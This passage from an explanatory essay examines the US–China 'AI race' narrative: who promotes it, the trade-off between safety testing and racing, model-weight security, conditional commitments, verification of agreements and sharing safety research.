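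The calculation assumes that the developer makes no progress while it tests. A company that keeps training its next model would fall less far behind. The calculation also leaves out lost sales, which make waiting more harmful to the developer, and the chance that the rival would slow down too, which makes it less harmful.

### Who promotes the race story

Managers and officials often get their estimate of the gap with a rival, or of China's intentions, from someone with an interest in the decision. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He also found no sign in Chinese public statements or the available evidence on investment that China was pursuing such a race.

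In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". Drawing on his work and other research, Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying to the technology industry. They think some people who promote the race story believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

Companies have a lot to gain from warning about rivals. Graylin says the loudest voices belong to AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money. OpenAI has cited competition with China when opposing limits on the use of copyrighted material, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri quotes, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Officials should ask for separate evidence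 each time companies make this argument, because they have used it against copyright rules, competition law and safety rules alike.

People with a stake in a claim can still be right, as Khrushchev was about the size of his army. Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings concern who tells the story of an AI race and how well public evidence supported it, and some of that evidence has changed. DeepSeek's founder has since told investors that AGI is the company's main line of work, although the Chinese government still does not seem to be organising a race.

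Readers might also weigh the backgrounds of the race story's critics. Graylin spent much of his career building technology businesses in China for American companies, and Abiri teaches at Peking University. Their backgrounds are no more reason to reject their evidence than a company's interest in selling AI is to reject the company's evidence.

Commercial interest doesn't fully explain events in 2026 either. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down, while Trump argued against it. Leading companies might benefit from limits that also hold back their competitors, but we wouldn't expect companies lobbying for lighter rules to support a slowdown. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. It repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip sales to China, which Rendall and colleagues observe a government determined to win would be unlikely to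 do.

### Policies that help whether or not China is racing

Better information is valuable because it can change the decision about testing. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of being one month behind and a 70% chance of being nine and a half months behind, which still averages about seven. If cutting the tests adds 5 points of accident risk, the expected loss is 25 from releasing now and 30 from waiting, so the managers should release now. If they could learn the true gap first, they would cut the tests only when the rival was close, and the expected loss would fall to 7.5.

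Getting such information requires people who can test Chinese models, track chips and read Chinese sources, and who make dated forecasts that others can score. The Cipher Brief recommends sharing intelligence with allies such as Japan and South Korea. Even with these efforts, unreleased models would be hard to see, and the information would help only officials and managers who were willing to wait when it was reassuring.

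People on both sides of the argument support protecting model weights. A thief who took them could reduce a seven-month gap to almost nothing. If China is not racing, protecting them still keeps dangerous models away from criminals and other governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would stop the best-equipped state attackers. Companies could not reach level four or five in a few months, so they would need to start long before they had a model worth stealing. They would also have to protect their methods. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's call.

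Some strategists want countries to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if stronger security kept hackers out, a frightened rival might have only missile strikes left to threaten. Governments that secure their laboratories therefore also need a way to reassure each other.

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back as long as others do. The companies' safety frameworks mostly use conditions to loosen safeguards when a rival is careless, but a developer could also promise stricter testing if its rivals do the same. If the rival wants restraint, both sides gain time. If it breaks the agreement, the developer loses only the time it takes to notice and respond. With the seven-month average lead, a paused developer would lose its lead about 4% of the time if a violation went unnoticed for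 two months. A lead can therefore help safety by making an agreement less dangerous to try.

Such a promise needs a condition that both sides can observe, like the start of a very large training run, and a response they have agreed on in advance. The US and China could negotiate both in the dialogue that Roytburg reported. Companies may be able to move sooner than governments because they can start by negotiating with their closest domestic competitors.

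Verification means checking that a rival is keeping an agreement. Inspectors might need access to data centres, records of where chips went and a way to recognise forbidden training without learning trade secrets. Inspections could let a country prove that it was not racing, and a country that was racing would have to refuse them or risk being caught. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the penalty for cheating must outweigh the gain, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

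Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties still applies if a secret project could win before inspectors found it. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, inspectors would have to detect a large training run within weeks. Verification will also get harder, because better algorithms will eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres. Inspectors would therefore be able to see more under an agreement negotiated soon than under a later one.

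Countries can share some safety research without any agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country would benefit from a rival losing control of a superintelligent AI, so methods of preventing this could be worth sharing even with a government determined to win. Governments would have to choose what to share, since some methods that make models safer also make them more useful.
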